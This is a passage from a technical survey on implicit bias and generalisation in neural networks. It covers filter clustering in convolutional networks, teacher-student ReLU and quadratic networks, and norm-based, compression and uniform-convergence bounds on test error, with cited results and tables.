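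The guaranteed gap disappears when diverse inputs are less common. Two random examples then often include at least one that is not diverse, so the theorem for the large network applies only with a high δ, while the small network is more likely to receive an example that reveals a missing pattern. Brutzkus and Globerson note that their bound gives no gap when p₊ and p₋ are both at most 0.7. If the two shares are equal, the lower bound for k = 2 exceeds two examples only when the share is above about 0.77. Larger networks may still generalise better below that point, but the theorem does not prove it.

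The network in this task also has very limited capacity at any width. Its output depends only on which of the four patterns occur in the input, and there are 15 possible combinations. Its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way) is therefore at most 15, so differences in capacity have little effect on comparisons between widths. But this bound also means that classical theory already guarantees generalisation at every width, given enough examples. The task shows how extra filters can help training find a better rule, but not how networks that can fit tens of thousands of random labels avoid overfitting.

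### A test on handwritten digits

In the MNIST experiment described earlier, most of the 120 filters in a trained network lay close to one of four cluster centres. Brutzkus and Globerson used the same centres to test whether a large network learns better filters than a small one. The network applies 3×3 filters, takes the maximum over 2×2 squares of neighbouring responses, and feeds the results into a fully connected layer.

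They built a new network whose only filters were the four centres, kept those filters fixed, and trained just the first layer's biases and the fully connected layer. For comparison, they trained all the layers of four-filter networks from random starting weights.

Across a range of training set sizes, the network with the cluster centres had a lower test error than the randomly initialised small network and nearly matched the 120-filter network. For the randomly initialised networks, Brutzkus and Globerson tried six combinations of learning rate and initialisation scale and reported the best result for each training set size. They used only one combination for the networks with cluster centres, so more careful tuning cannot explain their advantage. They also ran the experiment with 4×4 and 7×7 filters.

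The right four filters are thus almost enough for this task, and training the large network is one way to find them. The experiment does not isolate the effect of clustering on test error, because it includes no large network that fits the digits without clustered filters. It also uses Adam and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, which are far from the theorem's conditions.

A convolutional network with clustered filters can be compressed by merging them. If one ReLU filter is c times a second, with c positive, its responses are c times as large at every position, and max-pooling preserves that factor. The network can then drop the first filter and add c times its outgoing weights to those of the second. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) derives this rule for networks with two convolutional layers and shows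 that the output does not change. In practice, clustered filters are only nearly parallel, so merging them changes the output slightly.

### Detecting a pattern among distractions

Brutzkus and Globerson returned to max-pooling in *An optimization and generalization analysis for max-pooling networks* (2021), which studies a task where the network has to detect a pattern that reveals the class among spurious ones. They proved that training can reach a global optimum and that the network can generalise well even when it is highly overparameterised. In their experiments, convolutional networks significantly outperformed fully connected ones.

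XOR detection shows why shared filters help with such tasks. A convolutional filter applies the same two weights at every position, so an example with (1, 1) in the third position also teaches the network to detect (1, 1) in the seventh. A fully connected neuron has separate weights for each of the d positions. If (1, 1) never occurs in the seventh position during training, the neuron gets no direct signal about how to respond to it there. Part of the good generalisation in these experiments therefore comes from the architecture, and implicit bias can explain only which of the solutions the architecture allows is chosen.

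### Do filters cluster in other convolutional networks?

Early alignment also occurs in convolutional networks with small starting weights. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Initial Condensation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the filters of a two-layer network turn towards one direction, determined by the training data, within a certain period of training. They observed the same behaviour in experiments under broader conditions than the theorem assumes. XOR detection needs four directions, so this result describes a stage of training and not necessarily the final network.

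*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* reports an MNIST experiment on a network that had one convolutional layer with 32 filters of size 3×3, a tanh activation and very small starting weights. When training accuracy reached 100 per cent, the filters had clustered around two opposite directions, and test accuracy was 97.62 per cent. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so tiny filters all follow approximately the same linear equations. The direction that grows fastest under these equations, or its opposite, comes to dominate every filter. A ReLU has a kink at zero, which allows different filters to turn towards different patterns.

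The same overview examined ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. The filters in its last convolutional layer formed clear groups, but those in its first layer were much less clustered, so clustering in one layer of a deep network is weak evidence of clustering in the others.

In a much larger survey, *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) analysed millions of filters from depthwise convolutions in networks trained on ImageNet. In a depthwise convolution, each filter processes a single channel, and a separate layer then combines the channels. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter with a single number. Most filters resembled one of about ten patterns, such as a bright centre with a dark surround. The patterns appeared in every layer, whereas filters from ordinary convolutions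 showed no visible structure.

This clustering is looser than in XOR detection. Babaiee and colleagues counted a 7×7 filter as clustered if its cosine similarity to one of the autoencoder's reconstructions was above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Chance still cannot explain the result, because the cosine similarity between two random filters of this size is typically only about 0.14 in absolute value.

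They also report that more accurate models generally had more clustered filters, but their figures for the ConvNeXt V2 family show a more complicated relationship. The table compares models trained on the standard ImageNet images with models also trained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection.

| Model size | Accuracy, standard images | Filters clustered | Accuracy, with ImageNet-22k | Filters clustered |
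|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 83.0% | 97.33% | 83.9% | 98.16% |
| Large | 84.3% | 90.82% | 86.6% | 96.63% |
| Huge | 86.3% | 82.08% | 88.7% | 92.41% |

At each size, the model trained on more images had higher accuracy and more clustered filters. But larger models had higher accuracy and fewer clustered filters, so the share of clustered filters alone does not predict accuracy.

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) reduced the list to eight filters. Most trained depthwise filters were close to one of these eight after its entries were multiplied by one constant and added to another. Networks that used only these eight filters, frozen during training, exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) replaced them with mathematically defined filters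 that smooth the image and then take differences between neighbouring points. In a reduced version of ConvNeXt, eight such filters gave almost the same accuracy as filters learned from scratch.

These results show that image recognition needs very few kinds of depthwise filter, much as four filters nearly sufficed for MNIST. They are weaker evidence about implicit bias, because ConvNeXt's standard training recipe includes weight decay, which can itself cause clustering. The similarity of the filters across architectures may also reflect the structure of natural images more than a bias of gradient descent.

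## Teachers with several neurons

When the teacher is a ReLU network and the student has more neurons than the teacher, the extra neurons can share a teacher neuron's direction, cancel one another, shrink to zero, or settle at values that keep training from reaching an exact fit. The outcome depends partly on whether the loss covers a finite training set or all possible inputs.

### One teacher neuron

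The simplest nonlinear teacher is a single ReLU neuron, y = σ(v·x), for a unit vector v. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) proved that training both layers by gradient flow on the squared loss, from small, balanced weights, fits this teacher's labels on a finite training set for any student width. The main condition is that every training input lies less than 45 degrees from v, so all labels are positive and any two inputs are less than 90 degrees apart. The inputs must also span the whole space.

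Training has two phases. In the first, early alignment, every update to a neuron with a positive output weight adds positive multiples of some inputs to the neuron's weight vector. Because the inputs are less than 90 degrees apart, this raises the neuron's response to all of them. The neuron switches on for one input after another until it is active on the whole training set, and it turns towards D, the average of y x. A neuron with a negative output weight instead switches off for one input after another and then stops moving.

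In the second phase, the remaining neurons are active on every training input, so together they act like one linear neuron. They grow and turn together from D towards v, and the loss falls exponentially. At any fixed initialisation scale, small angles between the neurons can remain however long training lasts. As the scale goes to zero, the final network approaches one in which every nonzero neuron points exactly along v. That network equals the teacher on all inputs.

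Width matters little here, because the student needs only one neuron that starts with a positive output weight and is active on some training input. With random starting weights, a student with m neurons meets this and two minor conditions with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, or 99.7 per cent for 20 neurons. The required initialisation scale is far less realistic, since the theorem's bound is below 10^−1080 for ten training inputs. Chistikov and colleagues ran experiments with 200 neurons and scales down to about 10^−8. The inputs' angles to v were spread around 45 degrees, so many inputs broke the main condition, but the largest angle between active neurons still shrank as the scale did.

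The limiting network has the fewest possible directions but not always the lowest norm. For example, when v = (0, 0, 1) and the inputs (0.8, 0.4, 1), (0.8, −0.3, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) all have label 1, one neuron along v fits all three labels with |a|‖w‖ = 1. Two neurons with a_j w_j equal to (0.24, −0.08, 0.784) and (0, 0.14, 0) also fit them, and their sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖ is 0.96. The second neuron's weight vector can be short because the neuron is active only on the first input and doesn't have to produce any particular value on the other two.

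Chistikov and colleagues worked out exactly when such a saving exists for training sets with as many inputs as dimensions. Divide the inputs into two groups. Let p be a nonzero vector whose product with each input is zero or positive in the first group and zero in the second, and let q be a vector with the groups reversed. If

cos(angle between p and q) < sin(angle between p and v)

for every choice of groups, p and q, then the networks along v are the ones with the lowest norm. If any choice reverses the inequality, none of them is. Perpendicular inputs always satisfy the condition, which agrees with the earlier result of Boursier and colleagues. Those authors had conjectured that gradient flow also favours the lowest norm for other inputs, and the theorem can be read as refuting this.

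### What an exact fit leaves open

Most theory for several teacher neurons assumes Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. An exact fit must then equal the teacher everywhere, and this alone restricts where the student's neurons can point. As with linear teachers, for each line through the origin, the V-shaped parts of the student neurons whose weight vectors lie on that line must add up to those of the teacher neurons on the same line.

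When all output weights in both networks are fixed at +1 and the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent, every neuron in a student that fits the teacher exactly must point in the same direction as a teacher neuron or be zero. A student neuron off the lines through the teacher's weight vectors would add a V-shape that no other neuron could cancel, and a neuron pointing opposite to a teacher neuron would prevent the linear parts from matching. Clustering in this case therefore follows from the exact fit and is not evidence of implicit bias.

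When output weights can have both signs, neurons can cancel each other. Two neurons with output weights 3 and −3 can share any weight vector without affecting the output. Once the student fits exactly, training would leave such a pair in place.

Zhou and Ge, in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, used weight decay to remove these pairs. They assume that the teacher's neurons point in clearly different directions and lie in a subspace with few dimensions, r. A further condition ensures that the teacher's quadratic part reveals this whole subspace. After subtracting the labels' average and linear part, their algorithm has three stages:

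1. **One large gradient step.** This moves every student neuron approximately into the teacher's subspace. With enough neurons, at least one lands near each teacher neuron.
2. **A convex problem.** The algorithm keeps the directions fixed and adjusts only the neurons' sizes, with a penalty on the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖.
3. **Gradient descent on both layers.** Each round runs until it converges, and then the algorithm halves the weight decay.

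The student recovers the teacher in polynomial time. As the error goes to zero, every student neuron either lines up with a teacher neuron or vanishes. A student neuron pointing in exactly the opposite direction also counts as lined up, because the student has a separate linear term that can make up the difference.

Weight decay selects the teacher's directions because the fit with the lowest norm has no pairs of neurons that partly cancel each other. For example, two student neurons that contribute 1.5 and −0.5 along a teacher neuron's direction can match its output weight of 1, but their total |a_j|‖w_j‖ is 2, while a single student neuron can match it with a total of 1. Let δ_j be the angle between student neuron j and the nearest teacher neuron. Zhou and Ge showed that, at the best solution for weight decay λ, the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖δ_j² is at most of order λ. A smaller λ therefore allows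 less weight on neurons that point away from every teacher neuron.

In earlier analyses, gradient descent found the teacher's subspace in the first few steps and then trained only the output layer. The neurons' directions within the subspace stayed random, so the network needed more neurons to be more accurate. If gradient descent also trains the hidden layer later, the required width depends only on the teacher and not on the target accuracy, although it still grows exponentially with r.

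The proof has little bearing on ordinary training because it relies on an explicit penalty and its second stage replaces the part of training that Zhou and Ge could not analyse. They describe convergence when both layers are trained throughout as an open problem.

### Where training gets stuck

A student with fewer neurons than its teacher cannot fit the teacher exactly. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* Their teachers have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and equal output weights, the inputs are Gaussian with unlimited data, and the activation is the error function. They proved that the gradient is zero when some student neurons copy one teacher neuron each and others average a group of teacher neurons. In the best arrangement of this kind, all but one of the student neurons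 copy. With three student neurons and five teacher neurons, two would copy and the third would average the remaining three. In their experiments, gradient flow reached either this arrangement or one in which every student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. Results for ReLU were similar.

A student with as many neurons as its teacher can fit it exactly, but gradient flow often fails to find that fit. Huang and colleagues trained students from 10,000 random starts to fit a ReLU teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons, again with unlimited Gaussian data and with all output weights fixed at +1. The final losses fell into separate levels, each corresponding to a different number of student neurons that pointed away from their teacher neuron.

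| Student neurons | Exact fit | One reversed neuron | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13% | 28% | 29% | 19% | 8% |
| 18 | 59% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 9% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0% |

A neuron that points exactly opposite its teacher neuron has its kink in the same place, and its output differs from the teacher neuron's only by a linear function. The other neurons' weights change to compensate for this error, which removes the gradient that would turn the reversed neuron around.

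An extra neuron makes the minima with one reversed neuron unstable, but some with two or more persist. These persistent minima use the extra neuron, so adding a zero neuron to a narrower student's minimum does not produce them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. A second table by Huang and colleagues gives 64 per cent for 18 neurons and 77.5 per cent for 19 under the same kind of training. When both layers were trained, the figures were 68 and 99.5 per cent.

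Because the output weights were fixed at +1, a student could reach zero loss only if each surplus neuron pointed in one of the teacher's directions or shrank to zero. Extra width therefore led to clustering by helping training reach zero loss.

With a finite training set, students can fail in another way. Sandbrink and colleagues used 10,000 Gaussian inputs to train students with biases and as many neurons as the teacher. They compared three arrangements of teacher neurons. In the first, the neurons' directions are as different as possible and half the output weights are negative. The second uses random directions. In the third, all directions lie within 22.5 degrees of a common one and all output weights are positive. The table gives the share of 1,500 runs that reached an exact fit.

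| Teacher neurons | Input dimensions | Spread out | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

Both the directions and the signs matter. Spread-out teachers with equal signs, and similar teachers with mixed signs, were only slightly easier than the third arrangement.

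Many failures with similar teachers came from neurons whose kinks had moved past the edge of the data. Such a neuron is either inactive on every training input and stops learning, or active on all of them and acts as a linear function. This cannot happen with unlimited Gaussian data, which have no edge. Sandbrink and colleagues analysed two-neuron teachers with unlimited data, no biases, and output weights always set to their best values. In that setting, only teachers with opposite signs had local minima other than the exact fit. With 10,000 training examples and ordinary gradient flow, however, students did slightly worse on the equal-sign teachers, so an infinite-data analysis can wrongly predict which teachers are harder to learn from finite data.

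Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly kept more neurons within the data and raised the success rate, but switching to Adam did not.

### Recovering the teacher's weights

If wide students reliably place some neurons on the teacher's directions, we can use them to reconstruct an unknown network. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) does this by training several overparameterised students to imitate the same target network, then clustering the students' weight vectors. Vectors that recur across students correspond to the target's neurons. Surplus neurons that cancel one another can point anywhere, so we wouldn't expect their directions to agree between students with different random starts.

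The method recovers a weight vector only up to symmetries of the activation function. For ReLU, it cannot determine the vector's length, because the output weight can compensate for it. For tanh, it cannot determine the sign. Martinelli and colleagues recovered shallow and deep networks using less than 10 per cent more neurons per layer than the target. They also tested 150 synthetic targets of varying difficulty. Sandbrink and colleagues note that a student of equal width can learn some of these targets, but students twice as wide rarely match the hardest ones.

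The need to compare several students suggests that clustering is incomplete, because one wide student would be enough if all its neurons ended on teacher directions.

### Quadratic students

With the activation z², even an exact fit on all inputs does not identify the teacher's neurons. A teacher with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) computes p² + q² for an input (p, q). Since

p² + q² = ½(p + q)² + ½(p − q)²,

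a student whose two neurons lie at 45 degrees to the teacher's computes the same function, and so does any other rotation of the pair. In general, the output depends only on the matrix WᵀW, where the rows of W are the weight vectors.

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, asked which of these solutions SGD finds. They use a new Gaussian input at every step, so the analysis concerns unlimited data. Both networks have fixed output weights. With three teacher neurons and six student neurons, the exact solutions form a continuous 12-dimensional set. For small step sizes, SGD reaches the solution closest to the starting weights. The initial products between student and teacher neurons determine that solution, and the prediction computed from them stays constant throughout training.

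This is a clear implicit bias, but it favours neither low norm nor clustering. Every exact fit has the same WᵀW, whose trace is the squared weight norm, so all the solutions have equal norms. They are also almost equally far from a random start. If the initial products have a typical size of 0.01 relative to the neurons' squared length, the distances to the nearest and farthest solutions differ by less than 2 per cent. SGD essentially keeps the slight orientation of the starting weights.

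Extra width hardly speeds up learning either. The student first spends a long time on a plateau, where its neurons are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's. When the step size grows in proportion to the width, the reduction in loss grows like exp(16t/p*), where p* is the number of teacher neurons and t is training time. Student width affects only the factor multiplying this exponential. For three teacher neurons, the formula of Bocchi and colleagues gives a time to escape the plateau of about 1.35 for a student with three neurons and 1.26 for an infinitely wide one. These times define escape as halving the loss and assume an initial product size of 0.01.

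With a finite training set, the question is again which exact fit generalises. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies the case where the number of neurons grows in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of examples in proportion to d². Recovery here means finding the teacher's matrix, because the teacher's individual neurons can't be identified. The table lists values computed from the paper's formulas for noiseless labels and a teacher with d/2 neurons. The last three columns are in units of d².

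| Student neurons | Examples for recovery, no penalty (conjecture) | Examples for recovery, vanishing weight decay | Interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.55d | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.408 |
| 0.75d or more | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.438 |

Above the interpolation threshold, Martin and colleagues expect the exact fit that training reaches to be isolated, apart from rotations of the neurons. Recovering the teacher below the threshold therefore requires training to choose well among many exact fits. At a width of 0.55d, gradient flow without a penalty recovers the teacher with only about 2 per cent fewer examples than the threshold. At 0.75d it needs as many examples as the threshold, while vanishing weight decay still needs about 3.5 per cent fewer. The values in the column without a penalty come from a conjecture that many simulations support, and those in the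 other two columns come from a partly heuristic calculation.

In this setting, extra neurons raise the number of examples needed until the width reaches 0.75d, beyond which they make no difference. Without weight decay, the initialisation scale also matters. In simulations with a 0.7d-neuron student and the same teacher size, it affected the test error when examples were scarce, but not above the interpolation threshold.

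## What low norm and clustering say about test error

The argument from simpler weights to better predictions has four premises:

- Training reaches a network with a low norm for its margin, or with few distinct neuron directions.
- The networks that are at least this simple form a class of low capacity.
- Every function in a class of low capacity has nearly the same error on the training set as on new data.
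- The target is simple enough for some network in the class to fit the training data.

The last premise is about the task, not the algorithm. It is needed because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Gerbelot and colleagues state. For any learning rule, there is a noiseless target on which the expected error after n examples is at least ½ − n/(2N), where N is the number of possible inputs. With 20-bit inputs and 1,000 examples, this lower bound is 49.95 per cent. A preference for low norm can therefore help only on tasks suited to low-norm networks.

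### A norm bound without the width

Rademacher complexity is a common measure of the capacity of a function class. To compute it, we assign each of the n training inputs a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs correlate best with those signs. The complexity is this best correlation averaged over all choices of signs, so it is high for a class that can fit random labels.

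For a two-layer ReLU network, let C be the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖ over all neurons. The network's correlation with the random signs is a sum of the neurons' correlations, each weighted by |a_j|‖w_j‖. It can therefore be at most C times the best correlation that a single neuron with a weight vector of length 1 can reach. If no input is longer than B, that best correlation averages at most 2B/√n, so the complexity of the class is at most

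2BC/√n.

The number of neurons does not appear in the bound above. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, credit Bartlett's 1998 work with showing that the size of the weights can replace much of the dependence on width. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound that does not involve width, and the bound above is its two-layer case.

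A standard theorem turns this into a bound on test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every network in the class satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with y f(x) < γ) + 4BC/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here γ is a margin chosen in advance. The middle term grows with the norm and shrinks with the margin. In a balanced network, C is half the squared norm, so C/γ is 1 divided by twice the normalised margin. The last term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative.

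Take a linear teacher of length 1, inputs no longer than 1, and no input closer than 0.2 to the teacher's boundary. A student whose neurons all lie on the teacher's line can reproduce w*·x with C = 2, and it reaches γ = 0.2 on every example. With δ = 0.01 the bound gives:

| Examples | Norm term | Last term | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.15 | none (above 1) |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 45% |
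| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.04 | 0.005 | 4.5% |

With 10,000 examples, the bound on test error is barely better than guessing, which is very loose because the student in this example makes no errors. But the bound is the same for two neurons as for two million, whereas a bound based on counting weights would be useless for the wider network.

Low norm relative to other exact fits is not enough for an informative bound. Suppose the n inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, with half of the labels +1 and half −1. The lowest-norm exact fit has C = √(2n), which makes the norm term 5.7 for every n. The bound should be uninformative here, because a network can fit any such labels with this norm, including random ones. The theorems showing that gradient flow comes close to the lowest norm on perpendicular inputs therefore give no guarantee about test error.

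The 2015 bound also gets looser with depth, because it multiplies the norms of all the layers and doubles with each additional layer. Golowich and colleagues reduced the doubling to a factor that grows like the square root of the depth, and under further conditions removed the explicit dependence on depth. Their bounds still contain the product of the norms, and they call the assumption that it stays bounded "quite restrictive in practice". *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a later bound that also doesn't depend explicitly on width.

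### Counting directions instead of neurons

Neurons whose input weight vectors point in the same direction act as one neuron, so a network with K distinct directions in d dimensions can be described with K(d + 1) numbers. A network with 1,000 neurons in 50 dimensions has 51,000 weights, but if the neurons share four directions, 204 numbers are enough.

Suppose each number is stored in 8 bits. A function that errs on a share ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). If the class contains N functions, the chance that any function this bad fits the data is at most N e^(−εn). Setting this to δ gives

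test error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n

for every function in the class with no training errors. For 204 numbers, ln N is about 1,131, and with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the bound is 11 per cent. For all 51,000 weights it would be 28, or 2,800 per cent.

A leaky ReLU network with two tight clusters does even better, because its decision boundary is nearly a plane. Sarussi and colleagues note that standard theory then gives an error of order √(d/n) for n examples in d dimensions. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 7 per cent for 10,000 examples in 50 dimensions. If the network makes no training errors, the rate improves to d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

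These calculations count the functions in a class fixed before seeing the data. Finding clusters after training does not meet that condition, because any trained network belongs to some tiny class that one could name afterwards, such as the networks with exactly its own four directions. A valid count must include every network with any four directions, as the count based on 204 numbers does. It must also allow for K being unknown beforehand. Dividing δ among K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in shares of 1/(K(K + 1)), does this and adds only ln 20, or about 3, to the numerator when K is 4.

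The harder problem is that real clusters have some width, so the trained network is not in the small class, and merging its clusters changes its outputs.

### Compression arguments

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from the trained network f and look for a simpler one, g. Suppose g has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, and its outputs differ from those of f by at most γ on every training example. Then, with high probability, the test error of g is at most

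(share of training examples that f fits with margin below γ) + a term of order √(q log r / n).

Only the class of possible compressed networks g has to be fixed in advance, not a class containing f. For clustered networks, g could be f with each cluster merged into one neuron, and the clusters only have to be tight enough to keep g's outputs within γ of f's.

The guarantee is for g, and it applies to f only if the two behave alike on all inputs, not just on the training set. For two clusters, the cluster theorem shows that they do outside a narrow band around the boundary. The test error of f is then at most that of the linear classifier plus the share of new inputs that fall inside the band. In Sarussi and colleagues' small-initialisation experiments, that share went to zero.

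Compression also shows that low norm and few neurons are related. Arora and colleagues compress a linear classifier of margin γ to about 1/γ² nonzero weights by keeping each weight with a probability proportional to its square and rescaling the ones they keep. Neurons can be sampled in a similar way. If we draw k neurons with probabilities proportional to |a_j|‖w_j‖, rescale each so that this product is C, and average them, the average equals f(x) in expectation, with a typical error of at most CB/√k. In the linear-teacher example, 400 draws reduce that error to half the margin regardless of the network's width or its neurons' directions, so a network can be compressible without any clustering.

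For deep networks, Arora and colleagues rely on a different property, noise stability. When they added noise to one layer of a trained 19-layer image classifier, VGG-19, the noise faded as it passed through the later layers, so the compression can make larger errors in each layer. Their bound for this network was many orders of magnitude below earlier norm-based bounds, the best of which was about 10^15. It was also lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on shuffled labels.

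Even so, the bound guarantees nothing for this network. Although the effective number of parameters was about 1 per cent of the true number in several late layers, it was 3.5 million in the sixth layer alone, far more than the 50,000 training images. Training also used weight decay and dropout, so implicit bias cannot be the only cause of the stability.

### A complete argument in one dimension

Most of these results assume that training has already found a simple network. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove every step, including this one, for one-dimensional inputs. The teacher is a two-layer ReLU network with r neurons, and the sign of its output gives the label, so the label changes at most r times along the line. They train a wider student, including its biases, by gradient flow on the exponential or logistic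 loss.

The proof has three parts:

1. If the student is wide enough, the summed loss falls below the level at which every example must be correct. The required width depends on the shortest interval with a constant label, not on the number of examples.
2. From then on, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point. Safran and colleagues show that any KKT point has only a bounded number of kinks between two changes of label, so the final function has at most 32r + 67 straight pieces, whatever the student's width.
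3. A function with that many pieces changes sign a limited number of times. The VC dimension of the class is therefore of order r, and about (r/ε) log(1/ε) examples are enough for a test error of ε.

The limit of 32r + 67 depends only on the teacher, so the class is fixed before anyone sees the data. The argument also does not require a low norm, because every KKT point here has few pieces. Convergence to a KKT point does not guarantee a good margin bound, since the point can have a much higher norm than necessary. The student still needs extra width for the fit. With the same initialisation, for some teachers, a student with fewer than about 1.3r neurons has at least a 25 per cent chance of never reaching a low average loss on new data.

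The theorem's constants are far from practical. It requires about 490,000 neurons and hidden weights with a starting standard deviation of about 10^15 when the teacher has three neurons, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the shortest interval is 0.1, and there are 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of failure. Such large weights keep the kinks almost still while the network fits the data. The surplus kinks disappear only in the limit of endless training, when the weights have grown far beyond even this starting size. The second and third parts of the proof are more useful because they hold for any initialisation that leads to a good fit.

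### Norm growth as a clock

The norm keeps growing during classification training. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, examined this growth in a perceptron (a linear classifier) learning from a linear teacher. The norm affects which examples dominate the logistic loss, so they calculated the best direction for each fixed norm. These directions qualitatively matched the path of ordinary training.

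At a very small norm, all examples count equally, and the direction with the lowest training loss is the average of y x. At a very large norm, it is the maximum-margin direction. The test error was lowest in between, where it equalled that of the optimal Bayesian predictor. For this teacher, the maximum-margin solution is good, but training passes near a better one on the way to it.

With plenty of data, the ratio of the test error to its small-norm value at first fell like 1/√norm as the norm grew, along the same curve for every training set size. The best norm grew in proportion to n/d, the number of examples per dimension, so the ratio at the best norm falls like √(d/n). The small-norm error also falls like √(d/n), so the test error at the best norm falls like d/n, the rate that counting arguments give for a linear boundary.

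D'Amico and colleagues found similar curves for convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced the weight norm with spectral complexity, which combines how far each layer can stretch its input with a measure of how many directions the layer uses. They used the two trends to predict how fast the final test error falls with more data. The predicted exponent for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was 0.28, and the measured exponent was 0.25. The match was looser in other cases, such as the Vision Transformer on MNIST (0.47 against 0.54). Four other norms gave curves of similar shape but wrong predictions.

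In these experiments, the growing norm reflects training progress rather than the classifier's complexity, so the falling test error does not contradict the norm bounds.

### When norms and test error part ways

The raw norm is also a poor guide to test error across networks of different widths. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As in the 2014 experiments, test error kept falling as width grew well beyond the 128 neurons that were enough for zero training error. The norm of the hidden layer eventually rose with width, mostly because a wider network starts with more random weights, but the distance that the hidden weights moved from their starting point fell.

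They proved a bound based on that distance. Of the bounds they compared, only this one kept falling as the networks grew, but its value stayed far too large to guarantee anything. The same measurements showed that trained neurons in narrow networks were almost perpendicular to their starting directions, while those in wide networks had hardly turned. Neurons that stay near random directions cannot have gathered around a few directions, so clustering does not explain why the widest networks predicted best.

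Razin and Cohen raise a more radical objection in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020). They study matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix, using a product of several matrices trained by gradient flow. In a two-by-two example, the off-diagonal entries should be 1, the lower right entry should be 0, and the upper left entry, x, is free. The fit with the lowest norm has x = 0.

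From balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product cannot change sign, so if it starts positive, it cannot reach the −1 of an exact fit. Training can approach a fit only if x grows without limit while the lower right entry shrinks like 1/x. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. Yet the matrix becomes simpler in the sense that it is almost rank one, because one of its two singular values becomes much larger than the other. If the target for the lower right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the norm stays finite, but x still has to reach at least 100.

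Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro drew their 2014 conjecture about low norm from this same kind of model, a product of matrices without a ReLU. The counterexample shows that low norm cannot be the general rule even for such models. It does not affect the margin theorems for classification, which concern a different loss and a norm measured relative to the margin.

### Bounds that grow with more data

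A useful bound should fall at about the same rate as the test error as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this with five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. To make the networks comparable, they stopped each run when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

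| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from starting weights | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of 2.5 or more |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | rise by a factor of 4.8 or more |

The stopping rule ignores the hardest 1 per cent of examples, so a few points ever closer to the boundary cannot fully explain the growth. The growth also shows that either training was not finding the lowest norm or the task has no low-norm solution. *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network* (2019) proves that, in a wide enough two-layer network, the fit closest to the starting weights lies within a distance that depends on the target and the starting weights but not on the number of examples.

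Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that better norms would not solve the problem. All the bounds above rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and test error are close for every function in a class at once. The smallest class one could use contains only the functions that the algorithm produces. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases where every function in this class has test error below ε, but uniform convergence over the class gives no guarantee better than 1 − ε.

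This can happen in a linear classifier. Let each input consist of a signal, 0.1 times the label, followed by a million noise entries with a total squared length of 2. One step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples makes the weight vector w proportional to the sum of y_i x_i. On a new example, the signal contributes 100 × 0.1² = 1 to y w·x, while the noise contributes about ±0.02, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

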